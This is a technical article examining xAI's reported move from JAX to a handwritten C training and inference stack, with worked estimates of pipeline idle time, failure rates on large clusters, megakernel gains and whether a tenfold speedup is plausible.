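Suppose the inputs are 1, 1, 3 and 3. Their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so the normalised values are −1, −1, 1 and 1. If all the weights are 1 and the loss depends only on the first output, with a gradient of 1, the two averages are 0.25 and −0.25, and the gradients for the inputs are 0.5, −0.5, 0 and 0. An engineer who forgot the two averages would get 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the program would still run. The engineer can check the first gradient by raising the first input by 0.01 and seeing whether the first output rises by about 0.005.

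The functions also have to work together. The forward function saves $\mu$ and $s$ for the backward function. The backward function has to add its results to the stored gradients instead of overwriting them, since one array can feed several later operations. The program then has to reset all the gradients to zero before the next training step.

Costello recommends writing the backward pass by hand even when automatic gradients are available, and puts the gain at 10 per cent. In his view, specialised kernels already handle the difficult parts, and most of the rest is matrix multiplication. Each matrix multiplication in the forward pass requires two in the backward pass, one to compute the gradient for the inputs and one for the weights. The previous layer needs the input gradient immediately, but the weight gradient isn't needed until the optimiser runs. With handwritten code, an engineer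 can delay the weight calculation until the GPU would otherwise be waiting for data from other machines.

### Memory, kernels and number formats

llm.c doesn't have XLA to plan its memory, so it adds up the sizes of all its arrays at the start and reserves a few large blocks of memory for them. The CPU version has 16 sets of weights and 23 sets of intermediate results, and needs matching space for their gradients. The program stops with an error if a later batch has a different size, but a run that completes its first step won't run out of memory later.

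The simplest code can need far too much memory. In the CPU version, attention stores two arrays with a number for every pair of tokens. In the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, these arrays take up 4.8 gigabytes for a batch of four 1,024-token texts. With 8,192-token texts, they would take up 64 times as much memory, more than a GB300 GPU has. Flash attention, a kernel that works through the pairs in small blocks, never stores the full arrays. Karpathy thought flash attention would be too complicated to write himself, so he used the version in Nvidia's cuDNN library. He also replaced his own matrix multiplication with Nvidia's cuBLAS.

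He and his contributors wrote most of the other kernels themselves, often in six or more versions. The first version was usually a near copy of the C code, with the tokens divided among the GPU's threads. Later versions shared data through fast on-chip memory. They also read the assembly code and found that Nvidia's compiler was generating 32-bit loads where the GPU could load 128 bits at a time, so they created a data structure that forced it to use the larger loads. This work doesn't have to be done in C. *Llm.🔥* reports that a port to the language Mojo took 135.97 milliseconds per training step on a small Nvidia machine, against 135.77 for llm.c.

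Narrow number formats add more work. Nvidia's 4-bit format can hold only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the program can divide every number in the block by 0.02, so that 0.12 becomes 6. A value of 0.05 then becomes 2.5, which the format can't hold, so the program has to store it as 2 or 3. Always rounding the same way can push the weights steadily in one direction. With stochastic rounding, which llm.c uses for its 16-bit numbers, the program picks one of the two nearest values at random, with odds that make the average correct.

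Engineers have to decide which arrays can tolerate this. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that Meta's engineers kept 32 bits for adding up gradients when they trained Llama 3. A JAX user must make the same decisions, but JAX inserts the ordinary conversions and differentiates through them.

### Sharing the work between GPUs

llm.c keeps all of the model's weights on every GPU and splits only the optimiser's running averages across GPUs. For the 1.6-billion-parameter GPT-2, Adam's averages take 12.8 gigabytes, or 1.6 gigabytes per GPU when eight GPUs share them. After the backward pass, a reduce-scatter gives each GPU the summed gradients for its share of the weights. Each GPU updates its share, and an all-gather sends the new weights to the others.

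This isn't nearly enough for Grok 4.8, whose weights alone take up five terabytes. xAI needed code that splits the weights too, with the right collective at each point in the forward pass and its counterpart in the backward pass. Engineers can call NCCL for these collectives, modify it, or write their own. Meta's engineers modified NCCL for Llama 3 because it cut the data into chunks and copied them through intermediate buffers, which was slow over long connections and took up GPU time.

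Costello gives an example of how handwritten communication code can reduce network traffic. Suppose eight GPUs share a layer and have to pass its result to the next group in a pipeline. After a reduce-scatter, each GPU holds an eighth of the result. Code made of separate modules tends to finish the layer first, which gives every GPU a full copy, and then send all eight copies. If each GPU instead sends only its eighth and the next group does the all-gather, the network carries an eighth as much data. Costello admits that code like this is fragile and hard to maintain.

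Transfers should also run while the GPUs are calculating. CUDA has streams for this, which are separate queues of work that a GPU can process at the same time. Karpathy's contributors added them to llm.c, but the results began to depend on which operation finished first, so he deleted every stream. llm.c now overlaps transfers and calculations less than it could, and a program for thousands of GPUs needs more overlap. Costello also avoids streams, but he measures how long each calculation and transfer takes and starts each transfer at the right moment.

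### The pipeline schedule

Splitting the layers into stages on different GPUs leaves some of the GPUs idle at the start and end of each training step. Let the pipeline have $p$ equal stages and the batch consist of $m$ small batches. A stage takes time $F$ for the forward pass of one small batch and $B$ for the backward pass. The last stage waits $(p-1)F$ for its first input, works for $m(F+B)$, and then waits $(p-1)B$ while the last gradients travel back to the first stage. Its idle share of the step is

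$$\frac{(p-1)(F+B)}{m(F+B)+(p-1)(F+B)} = \frac{p-1}{m+p-1}$$

The other stages are idle for just as long, at different times. With 16 stages and 64 small batches, each stage is idle for 15/79 of the time, or 19 per cent. With 256 small batches, that falls to 15/271, or 5.5 per cent. Real pipelines can be idle for more of the time because their stages aren't equal. *Efficient Training on Multiple Consumer GPUs with RoundPipe* (2026) reports idle shares of up to 30 per cent from this imbalance. Meta's engineers gave the first and last stages of Llama 3 one layer fewer each to even out the stages.

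The formula is the same whether or not the stages finish all forward passes before starting any backward pass, but memory use differs. In the common "1F1B" schedule, each stage starts alternating between one forward and one backward pass as soon as it can, and frees each small batch's memory after its backward pass. The second of four stages would run F1, F2, F3, B1, F4, B2 and so on. In C, each group of GPUs can follow such a list, but JAX's single-program approach makes that awkward.

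Other schedules reduce the idle time itself. *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism* (2024) calculates the following shares for 16 stages and 64 small batches:

| Schedule | Idle share | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1F1B | 22.1% | Alternates forward and backward passes |
| Interleaved 1F1B | 11.7% | Gives each GPU several thinner stages from different parts of the model |
| ZB-H1 | 12.0% | Delays the gradients for the weights |
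| ZB-H2 | 6.3% | Same, with more memory |
| ZB-V | 5.3% | Same, with layers running along the GPUs and back again |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the idle share of an interleaved schedule with $v$ thin stages per GPU as $(p-1)/(mv+p-1)$. Using four thin stages per GPU therefore reduces the idle share as much as quadrupling the number of small batches, but the GPUs have to exchange data more often. The ZB schedules use the same property of matrix multiplication as Costello does. The rest of the backward pass doesn't need the gradients of the weights, so a stage can calculate them when it would otherwise be idle.

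DeepSeek trained its V3 model with a schedule called DualPipe. The model's experts were on different machines, and sending tokens between them took about as long as the arithmetic, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DualPipe feeds small batches into the pipeline from both ends. Each GPU can then pair the forward pass of one batch with the backward pass of another, and compute for one while the other's tokens are on the network. Feeding from both ends requires two copies of the weights. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that other researchers later found this two-ended feeding unnecessary, and that their "cut-in-half" version needs only one copy.

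*SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes the training of DeepSeek-V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips with eight pipeline stages. Its engineers chose an interleaved schedule over DualPipeV, the one-copy version of DualPipe, because DualPipeV needed too much memory and exchanging tokens wasn't their bottleneck. Exchanging tokens may not be xAI's bottleneck either if it keeps each layer's experts within a rack. A schedule with a smaller idle share also isn't always faster. *A Tabular Schedule Abstraction for Communication-Aware Evaluation of Pipeline-Parallel LLM Training* (2026) points out that such a schedule can lose more time to transfers that it can't overlap with computation.

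Long texts make the problem worse because each small batch takes longer to pass through the pipeline. *BSIPipe* (2026) deals with this by scheduling pieces of a text separately. Costello similarly recommends sending the pieces through the pipeline one after another, then going through them in reverse order in the backward pass.

### Fitting the program to 220,000 GPUs

A GB300 rack has 72 GPUs, so the 220,000 GPUs in Musk's May post would fill about 3,056 racks. One possible layout for Grok 4.8 is a pipeline of 16 stages with one rack per stage, so each copy of the model would use 1,152 GPUs. The cluster could hold 190 copies, with 1,120 GPUs left as spares. The weights and Adam's averages would take about 22 gigabytes per GPU, less than a tenth of its memory.

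In this layout, the GPUs in a rack exchange tokens between experts over NVLink. The 800-gigabit network cards carry intermediate results from one stage to the next and, once per step, the gradients that the 190 copies have to add up. Each GPU has about 4.3 gigabytes of 16-bit gradients and has to send roughly twice that amount in an all-reduce, which takes about 0.09 seconds at the card's full speed. By comparison, a training step takes about 20 seconds in the Meta runs that *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes.

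The position of the racks also affects how long messages take. In Meta's network, a message to another rack in the same zone takes 7 times as long as one within the rack, a message to another zone takes 15 times as long, and a message to another building takes 30 times as long. Meta's engineers keep each copy of the model in one building, or even one zone, and send only gradients over the longest connections. The exact mapping that Musk described could be a table in xAI's program that lists each GPU's stage, its experts and the GPUs it sends data to.

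At this scale, xAI can't just keep the pipeline full by adding small batches. If each small batch is a single 8,192-token text, a GPU handles about 114 tokens of it, already fewer than the 256 that Costello considers the minimum for an efficient matrix multiplication. With 64 small batches for each of 190 copies of the model, one step would cover about 100 million tokens. With 256 small batches per copy, it would cover 400 million. Meta's largest batch for pretraining the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 was 16 million tokens. Shorter pipelines hardly help. Halving the pipeline to eight stages would double the number of copies sharing the same batch, so each copy would get 32 small batches and be idle for 7/39 of the time, or 18 per cent. Better schedules would therefore help xAI much more than a company with a few thousand GPUs.

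### When a machine fails

In an ordinary training run, every GPU waits for all the others at each step, so a single failure stops them all. Llama 3's pretraining on about 16,000 H100s was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Meta's engineers had planned 47 of these interruptions, some of them for updates. The other 419 happened about once every three hours, and confirmed or suspected hardware faults caused 78 per cent of them. Software restarted the run automatically in all but three cases.

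Salpekar and colleagues report that a later run on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. That is one every 2.6 hours across the whole run if each server has eight GPUs. They expect a failure every 18 minutes with 100,000 GPUs, and a full restart takes up to 10 minutes.

| Run at Meta | GPUs | Time between unexpected stops | Share of time spent training |
|---|---|---|---|
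| Llama 3 | 16,000 | About 3 hours | Over 90% |
| Later run | 32,000 | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Estimate with full restarts | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 44% |
| Estimate with partial restarts | 100,000 | 18 minutes | 80% |

At the same rate per GPU, a run on 220,000 GPUs would fail about every 8 minutes, which is less than the time it takes to restart, so it would make almost no progress. This estimate may be too pessimistic. At the per-GPU failure rate of the 32,000-GPU run, it would fail about every 23 minutes, though 10-minute restarts would still waste more than 40 per cent of the time. GB300s may also fail more or less often than the GPUs in Meta's runs.

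To restart, the program has to detect the failure, find a replacement GPU, reconnect all the GPUs and load the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the optimiser's averages. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, even with Meta's modified NCCL. A checkpoint for Grok 4.8 would be about 25 terabytes, which is too much to save after every training step, so the program also has to repeat the steps since the last save.

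Salpekar and colleagues avoid most of this by stopping only the copy of the model that contains the broken GPU while the others keep training. When the repaired copy is ready, it fetches the current weights from a healthy one and contributes zeros to the next sum of gradients, so it ends that step with the same weights as the others. In a test on 98,000 GPUs, this cut the pause after a failure from 10 minutes to 3. NCCL couldn't add and remove participants this way, so the researchers wrote a new all-reduce in which the CPU manages the connections and the GPUs move the data.

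xAI would need something similar for a run on its whole cluster. In the layout with 190 copies, losing one would reduce training speed by only half a per cent. But a single broken GPU would leave its rack with 71, and the program may need all 72 for its experts. xAI could keep whole racks in reserve, or use 64 GPUs per rack and keep eight as spares, which would cost it a ninth of its computing power. In either case the map of the cluster has to change during a run, so "exact" can't mean that the engineers wrote fixed machine addresses into the program.

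The new stack also needs tools for finding faulty machines. Meta's engineers used PyTorch's built-in recorder of collective operations to diagnose hangs in the Llama 3 training run. They later built a tool that works out which GPUs are waiting for which others. In tests with about 1,500 deliberate failures, it identified the right server 97.8 per cent of the time.

Some faults don't stop the run. In one of Meta's runs, a faulty machine made 32 of the model's two trillion weights jump to more than ten million. The 32 weights were next to each other in a single expert. To find faulty machines, Meta's engineers repeat the same calculation on many servers and compare the results. This works only if the program gives exactly the same answer every time. Karpathy made llm.c do this, but some of its kernels became much more complicated as a result.

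Engineers also cause failures, because they keep changing the code during runs that last for months. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) describes a system that can automatically restore an earlier version of the code. The system kept a run on 9,600 GPUs training for up to 97 per cent of the time. xAI needs automatic rollback more than most companies, since its software is new and still changing.

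Much of the recovery code can be tested without GPUs. Meta's engineers simulated 100,000 GPUs on CPUs and found that the copies took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. They cut this to 0.7 seconds before the real cluster was available.

### The inference engine

The replacement for SGLang can reuse the forward pass from the training code's description of the model, but it also needs extra kernels for decoding. The rest of the work is mostly ordinary systems programming.

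The scheduler decides every few milliseconds which requests to run. Suppose the KV cache has room for a million tokens and 100 requests are using 9,000 each. A new request with a 90,000-token prompt fits and leaves room for 10,000 tokens. But each of the 101 answers grows by one token per step, so the memory is full after 99 steps, or about a second. The scheduler then has to pause a request and either move its cache to the CPU's memory or delete it and recompute it later. A more cautious scheduler would have made the new request wait, but might have left memory unused if several answers had ended early.

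The cache manager tracks which block of memory holds which tokens. When many requests share instructions, it has to count the requests using each block. It can reuse a block for other tokens only when no requests are using it and the GPU has finished reading it. The manager also has to search for matching prompts and choose what to delete, which SGLang does with a tree.

If the model has experts, some GPUs will receive more tokens than others and make the rest wait. *Harvesting Expert-Parallel Bubbles for Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds these waits long and predictable enough to fit fine-tuning work into them. A simpler remedy is to put extra copies of the busiest experts on other GPUs, but the engine then has to measure the load and move weights while serving users.

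The sampler picks each token. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The temperature $T$ controls how varied the answers are. For three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 they are 87, 12 and 2 per cent. Many services also let developers drop unlikely tokens by keeping only the most likely ones needed to reach a chosen combined probability. If that is 90 per cent, the sampler at temperature 1 would keep the first two tokens, rescale them to 73 and 27 per cent, and draw one at random. The code is short, but it has to handle different settings for each request in the same batch without slowing down the GPU.

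Tool calls need more code around the model. When Grok needs a web search, it writes a request in a fixed format, and the engine has to detect it, stop showing text to the user and pass the request to the search program. The marker that opens a request may be spread over several tokens, so the engine has to hold back any text that could be the start of the marker. If the request has to follow an exact format, the engine can also give the sampler a list of the tokens allowed at each point. The cache manager needs a rule for whether to keep the conversation in memory while the tool is running, because a search may take a second but a coding agent's tests can take an hour.

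Before any of this, the engine has to load the weights. It reads the checkpoint, cuts each matrix into the pieces that different GPUs need, converts them to a narrower format and puts the numbers in the order that the kernels expect. Five terabytes would take at least 50 seconds through one 800-gigabit network card, but less than a second if each of the 72 GPUs in a rack fetched a different part through its own card. The storage system would probably be slower than the cards. A company that only serves finished models can tolerate a slow loader because it loads them rarely, but in reinforcement learning the engine has to load new weights throughout the run.

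## How much faster can the new stack be?

If xAI's JAX runs reached 11 per cent MFU, new software could make training at most about nine times as fast on the same chips and in the same number format, because MFU cannot exceed 100 per cent. That rules out a gain of more than ten times. Reaching the reported target of 50 per cent would make training about 4.5 times as fast.

A lower starting point leaves more room for improvement. A tenfold gain from 8 per cent would reach 80 per cent, which is about the most Costello thinks the chips' matrix multiplications allow.

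Musk may also have had a different comparison in mind. He was talking about "large training runs", and a JAX program that reached 11 per cent MFU on a few thousand GPUs might reach only 4 per cent on 220,000. A new stack at 40 per cent would then be ten times as fast. Or he may have meant the time a whole run takes, including failures. Meta's engineers estimated that partial restarts would raise the share of time spent training on 100,000 GPUs from 44 to 80 per cent, a 1.8-fold gain. With a 4.5-fold gain in MFU as well, a run would be about eight times as fast, provided the 11 per cent didn't already include the stops.

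### Newer chips and fewer bits

A before-and-after comparison can also show a tenfold gain that has little to do with software. These are the peak speeds of three Nvidia GPUs, in trillions of operations a second. The figures for the newer two come from Nvidia's GB200 rack specifications and from Verda, a cloud company that lists the GB300's speeds per GPU.

| GPU | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
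| H100 | 990 | About 2,000 | Not supported |
| GB200 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| GB300 | 2,500 | 5,000 | 15,000 |

If xAI moved a program from 16-bit arithmetic on H100s to GB300s and kept the same MFU, the program would run five times as fast with 8-bit arithmetic and fifteen times as fast with 4-bit arithmetic. xAI changed its hardware when it moved training to Colossus II, and the older Colossus 1 also had slow connections, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. A comparison between JAX on the old machines and C on the new ones would therefore measure differences in the chips and the network as well as the software.

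Changing the number format could be enough on its own to reach Musk's tenfold figure, if xAI's JAX runs used 16 bits and the new stack uses 8. On a GB300, 11 per cent of the 16-bit peak is 275 trillion operations a second. Ten times that is 2,750 trillion, which exceeds the 16-bit peak but is only 55 per cent of the 8-bit peak. JAX can also use 8-bit arithmetic, though, so little of that speedup would be due to C. The real gain from narrower formats is usually smaller than the difference in peaks, because some parts of the model have to stay in wider ones.

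Published peak speeds can also mislead, because many assume sparsity, a mode in which the GPU skips half the numbers because they are zero. Language model training rarely uses it. NVIDIA's page on the DGX version of the GB300 rack lists an 8-bit speed of 720,000 trillion operations a second "without sparsity" for the whole rack, while Verda's figure works out to half that. Dividing by the larger number halves the MFU calculated for the same run.

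### JAX's own tenfold gain

Nvidia has achieved almost the gain that Musk forecast, on the same type of chip, while still using JAX. It reports making JAX nearly ten times as fast at training DeepSeek-V3 in six months, using 256 GB300 GPUs. The model has 671 billion parameters, about 37 billion of them active per token. JAX ended at 1,025 trillion operations a second per GPU, so it must have started at just over 100. DeepSeek originally trained the model mostly in 8 bits. If Nvidia did too, JAX went from about 2 per cent of the GPU's peak 8-bit speed to 21 per cent.

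So a JAX program on GB300s could be slow enough for a tenfold speedup. But the speedup didn't require a new language. PyTorch's training software, TorchTitan, became about six times as fast on the same machines. NVIDIA's post is undated, so the faster version of JAX may have come too late for xAI.

Megatron was the fastest software in these tests, at 1,648 trillion operations a second, 1.6 times as fast as JAX. NVIDIA compares this with an earlier 606 trillion on the GB200 and presents the difference as progress between chip generations, but most of that gain probably came from software as well, unless Megatron used 4-bit arithmetic. According to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, the GB300 has the same 8-bit and 16-bit speeds as the GB200 and is better only in 4-bit arithmetic and memory.

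These results give a rough idea of what xAI could expect if its models resemble DeepSeek-V3. How much faster the new stack can be depends on which peak the 11 per cent refers to, and nobody has reported that.

| Software on GB300s | Speed per GPU, trillion operations a second | Gain over 11% of the 16-bit peak | Gain over 11% of the 8-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAX, after Nvidia's work | 1,025 | 3.7 times | 1.9 times |
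| Megatron | 1,648 | 6.0 times | 3.0 times |

By this estimate, xAI's engineers would have to beat Megatron by a wide margin to get close to a tenfold speedup. But NVIDIA's tests went up to only 1,024 GPUs. JAX and TorchTitan kept 97 per cent of their speed per GPU when scaled from 256 to 1,024 GPUs, and Megatron kept 98.5 per cent. A run on 220,000 GPUs may lose much more, so a stack designed for one cluster could have a larger advantage at that scale.

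### What C changes in a training step

Making one part of a program faster helps only as much as that part contributes to the total time. Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, puts this in a formula. If a change makes a fraction $p$ of the running time $s$ times as fast, the whole program becomes

$$S = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

times as fast. Suppose a training step takes 20 seconds and the GPUs spend 2 of them waiting for Python. Then $p$ is 0.1. Even if C removes the wait completely, the program becomes only 1/0.9, or 1.11, times as fast.

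The table below extends this example. All its numbers are invented, but they give an MFU of 11 per cent. The arithmetic takes 5 seconds and would take 2.2 seconds at the chips' full speed. Each column keeps the improvements from the column before it.

| Seconds per step | JAX | No Python overhead | Better scheduling | Better kernels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.75 |
| Waiting for communication | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
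| Idle pipeline time | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Python overhead | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20 | 18 | 8 | 5.75 |
| Speed compared with JAX | 1 | 1.11 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| MFU | 11% | 12% | 28% | 38% |

Changing the language directly affects only the Python row, where 2 seconds is a generous allowance because JAX compiles the step in advance and Python only has to launch it. Better scheduling saves far more time by starting transfers earlier, so that they run during the arithmetic, and by giving idle pipeline stages work to do.

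The speedup from each improvement also depends on the order in which they are made, because small overheads take up a larger share of each step as the stack gets closer to the hardware's limits. If xAI fixed the scheduling first, the step would take 10 seconds, and the 2 seconds of Python would be a fifth of it. Removing those 2 seconds would then make the program 1.25 times as fast instead of 1.11.

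In a real step, these parts affect each other. Faster kernels leave less arithmetic time to overlap with the transfers, so the waiting time may grow. They also shorten each pipeline stage, which reduces the idle time.

C can help with scheduling indirectly. JAX makes complicated pipelines awkward, and writing their own code lets xAI's engineers decide exactly when each GPU does what. But Megatron and JaxPP, which are programmed largely in Python, also run such pipelines. If the new stack is three times as fast, most of the gain will probably come from design decisions that a Python-based framework could also implement.

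### Whole-model kernels in inference

Gaps between kernels matter more in inference, where a small model can produce a token in less than a millisecond. *Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025), from Stanford's Hazy Research laboratory, tested how much time an engine can save by removing these gaps. The tests used Meta's small Llama-1B model to answer one request at a time on an H100.

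The GPU has to read 2.48 gigabytes of weights for every token. At 3,350 gigabytes a second, it could generate about 1,350 tokens a second. But a typical engine launches seven kernels in each of the model's 16 layers. If the GPU stalls for 5 microseconds at each launch, it loses 0.56 milliseconds per token, and the rate falls to about 770 tokens a second. SGLang and vLLM used at most half of the memory's speed in this test, even though both already used CUDA graphs to reduce launch overhead.

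Spector and colleagues replaced all these kernels with a single one, which they called a megakernel. The H100 has 132 processors, and in a megakernel each of them works through its own list of small tasks. A processor checks a counter in memory and starts a task as soon as the results it needs are there, instead of waiting for the whole GPU to finish an operation. While it finishes one task, it can load the weights for the next.

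The megakernel used 78 per cent of the available memory bandwidth. It was more than 1.5 times as fast as SGLang and almost 2.5 times as fast as vLLM. On a B200, it was more than 3.5 times as fast as vLLM and again just over 1.5 times as fast as SGLang. Python prepared the task lists in advance and the GPU reused them for hundreds of tokens, so using Python didn't prevent the speedup.

Later projects have applied the idea to larger models and complete servers. *MPK* (2025) describes a compiler that turns an ordinary PyTorch model into a megakernel. The AI company Cohere wrote a megakernel by hand for North Mini Code, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, and built a server around the megakernel (*Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code*, 2026).

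| System | Model | Hardware | Requests at once | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spector and colleagues, May 2025 | Llama-1B | One H100 | 1 | Over 1.5 times SGLang |
| *MPK* | Five models | One A100, H100 or B200 | 1 | 1.0 to 1.7 times SGLang and vLLM |
| Cohere, generation only | North Mini Code | One H100 | 1 | 1.58 times vLLM |
| Cohere, complete server | North Mini Code | One H100 | Up to 8 | 1.25 to 1.41 times vLLM |
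| Spector and colleagues, September 2025 | Llama-70B | Eight H100s | Large batches | 1.22 times SGLang |

The last row comes from *We Bought the Whole GPU* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025). On 65,536 prompts, the megakernel processed 23,468 tokens a second and SGLang processed 19,170. Spector and colleagues warned that the megakernel was fragile research code but thought it could get much faster.

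### Why the gains shrink

Launching kernels takes about the same time whatever the batch size. *MPK* counts 293 launches per token for a model with 8 billion parameters. Together they take 1.1 milliseconds on a B200, or 0.2 milliseconds with CUDA graphs. A much larger model might need 2,000 launches, which would take 1.6 milliseconds at the CUDA graphs rate. In SemiAnalysis's test of DeepSeek R1, a step took about 9 milliseconds with 4 requests and 54 milliseconds with 128. Launches would therefore take up 17 per cent of the step with 4 requests and 3 per cent of the step with 128.

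The other stalls also matter less in large batches, because each kernel has more work to do between them. *One Megakernel is Not Enough* (Chatterjee, Joseph and Chauhan, 2026) reports that in one speech model, the time saved by splitting the work among four megakernels fell from 15.9 milliseconds with 16 requests to 0.65 with 64. Running the megakernels added a fixed 0.7 to 1.1 milliseconds, so ordinary kernels were 3 to 4 per cent faster at 48 and 64 requests. With another speech model, however, the megakernels' lead kept growing with batch size.

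With large batches, the remaining gain comes mostly from doing different kinds of work at the same time. Spector and colleagues tested their Llama-70B system with parts of it switched off. One part was a shared queue that gives processors new tasks as they become free. Without it, the system lost 14 per cent of its speed with 8,192 requests, but ran slightly faster with 1,024. Cohere changed only the order of the tasks in its megakernel and lost up to 19 per cent. Both losses came from changes to scheduling, with no change of programming language.

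The hardware also limits the speedup. On an A100, *MPK* cut the time per token for the 8-billion-parameter model from 14.5 milliseconds with SGLang or vLLM to 12.5. Reading the weights alone takes about 10 milliseconds, so no engine could be more than about 1.45 times as fast as SGLang or vLLM in that test without storing the weights in fewer bits or using a method such as speculative decoding.

A speedup can still look large if the baseline is slow. *MPK* is more than ten times as fast as plain PyTorch, but at most 1.7 times as fast as SGLang and vLLM in the one-request tests. If Musk announces a tenfold gain in inference speed, its significance will depend on what xAI compared the new engine with.

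Megakernels would help xAI most in giving very fast answers to a few users at a time. Open-source engines would compete with it there. LMSYS's *Chasing the Batch-1 Floor* (2026) describes work on this problem in SGLang, and mentions that the Chinese company Xiaomi announced 1,000 tokens a second for a trillion-parameter model. For ordinary traffic in large batches, a gain of 20 to 40 per cent over a well-tuned SGLang seems more realistic than a doubling or more.

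### Ceramic's 80 per cent

Training gains less than inference from removing the gaps between kernels, because its kernels are much larger. *MPK*'s developers made this point on Hacker News in 2025 when asked whether their method would also work for training.

Costello, who sells such software, is the most prominent person to argue that low-level code can still make a large difference. He says that cloud companies have tested Ceramic's stack, and he lists how much each of the methods behind its 80 per cent MFU on eight GPUs contributes:

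| Method | Gain |
|---|---|
| Write the backward pass by hand | 10% |
| Fuse as many operations as possible | 10% |
| Time each transfer explicitly instead of using CUDA streams | 10% |
| Delay the gradients of the weights until the GPU would be waiting | 5% |
| Move weights between GPUs instead of intermediate results | 10% |

If these gains multiply, the program becomes about 1.54 times as fast. This would take a stack from 50 to 77 per cent MFU, close to Ceramic's figure, but a stack at 11 per cent would reach only 17. So the methods on the supporter's list aren't enough to explain a tenfold gain. The old stack would also need to have had serious faults that these methods don't address.

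Eight GPUs are also the easiest case, since they need no pipeline and hardware failures are rare. The best published results on thousands of GPUs are about 55 per cent, for models without experts. If xAI matched that on 220,000 GPUs, which would be a remarkable achievement, training would be five times as fast as at 11 per cent. Mixture-of-experts models usually do worse, so a threefold speedup may be a better guess for Grok.

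### The argument in May

Musk's supporters mostly argued that software layers waste time. Basenor's *SpaceX Builds Custom AI Training Stack for 220,000 GPUs* (2026), an article from a Tesla accessories shop, claimed that every layer between a training job and the GPU wastes cycles and that the losses compound in a large cluster. It also argued that a pipeline is easier to tune when one company controls the whole stack.

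The point about tuning is stronger. Python's overhead doesn't add up over 220,000 GPUs, because every server runs its own copy of the program at the same time. But differences in timing between servers do become a bigger problem as the number of servers grows. If Python pauses on one server to clean up its memory, all the others may have to wait, and with tens of thousands of servers, one is nearly always pausing. C avoids these pauses, but engineers can also schedule Python's clean-up to run on every server at once.

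Sceptics such as Costello argued that a tenfold gain was possible only because xAI's old stack was so bad. Even gentic.news, which called the numbers an indictment of JAX on GPUs, cautioned that the cause might be a particular model architecture. Nvidia's results support the sceptics on this, since the same framework was ten times faster after six months of work. But they don't show that xAI was wrong to replace it. A company that has to do a lot of tuning anyway may prefer to do it in code its own engineers understand.

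### A fair test

To measure the gain in training, xAI would have to run both stacks with the same model, data, chips and number formats, and report how long each takes to reach a given loss. Tokens per second alone could overstate the gain. If the new stack processed twice as many tokens per second by using much larger batches, but the model then needed 1.5 times as many tokens to reach the same loss, training would be only 1.33 times as fast. The reported time should include failures and restarts, since avoiding them is one reason to write a new stack.

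The choice of JAX program for the comparison matters just as much. Comparing the new stack with xAI's old code would measure the gain from the whole project, while comparing it with JAX as Nvidia has since tuned it would measure the gain from leaving JAX. To isolate the effect of the language, the engineers could run the same pipeline schedule in both stacks.

For inference, the useful measure is tokens per second per GPU at a fixed speed for each user, with the same prompts, share of cached text and answer length. In one of Cohere's coding tests, the megakernel produced 1.28 times as many tokens per second as vLLM but took 13 per cent longer to finish, because its answers contained 45 per cent more tokens in total.

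xAI wouldn't need its whole cluster for this. A few hours on a few racks would be enough to compare the speed of the two stacks from the same checkpoint, and a smaller model trained from scratch on both would give the time to a given loss. Such a test would leave open how the new stack performs on 220,000 GPUs, but a long run at that size would produce the missing figures anyway.

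## What does the rewrite change in reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning uses both the new training software and the new inference software, so it is where xAI could gain most from having written both. A faster inference engine would shorten each step. Sharing code between the two programs could also simplify the transfer of new weights and make their calculations agree more closely. Other developers have achieved much of this with separately developed programs.

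### One step of the loop

A step starts with a set of tasks. SpaceXAI lists kernel optimisation among the tasks it used for Grok 4.6, so suppose each task is a slow GPU kernel for the model to speed up. The software picks 64 kernels, and the inference engine generates eight attempts at each, for a total of 512 rollouts. A scoring program runs each attempt and gives it a 1 if the new kernel is correct and faster than the old one, and a 0 otherwise.

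In GRPO, a widely used method, the training code compares each attempt with the others at the same task. If three of the eight succeed, the average score is 0.375. Each successful attempt then has an "advantage" of 0.625 and each failed one an advantage of −0.375. In its simplest form, the update is

$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i)$$

where $N$ is the number of rollouts, $A_i$ is the advantage of rollout $y_i$, and $\pi_\theta(y_i)$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ produces it. Changing the weights in the direction $g$ makes the successful attempts more likely and the failed ones less likely. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the task teaches the model nothing. After the update, the training code sends the new weights to the inference engine, and the next step begins.

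### Faster rollouts

Generation usually takes most of the time in reinforcement learning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 91 per cent for a maths model and 84 per cent for a coding model, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens. *RollPacker* (2025) reports about 70 per cent for generation, 5 to 13 per cent for scoring and 21 to 23 per cent for training. Generation's share was lower in *SRT* (2026), which used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and in *TAILROLL* (2026), which used models with 14 and 32 billion.

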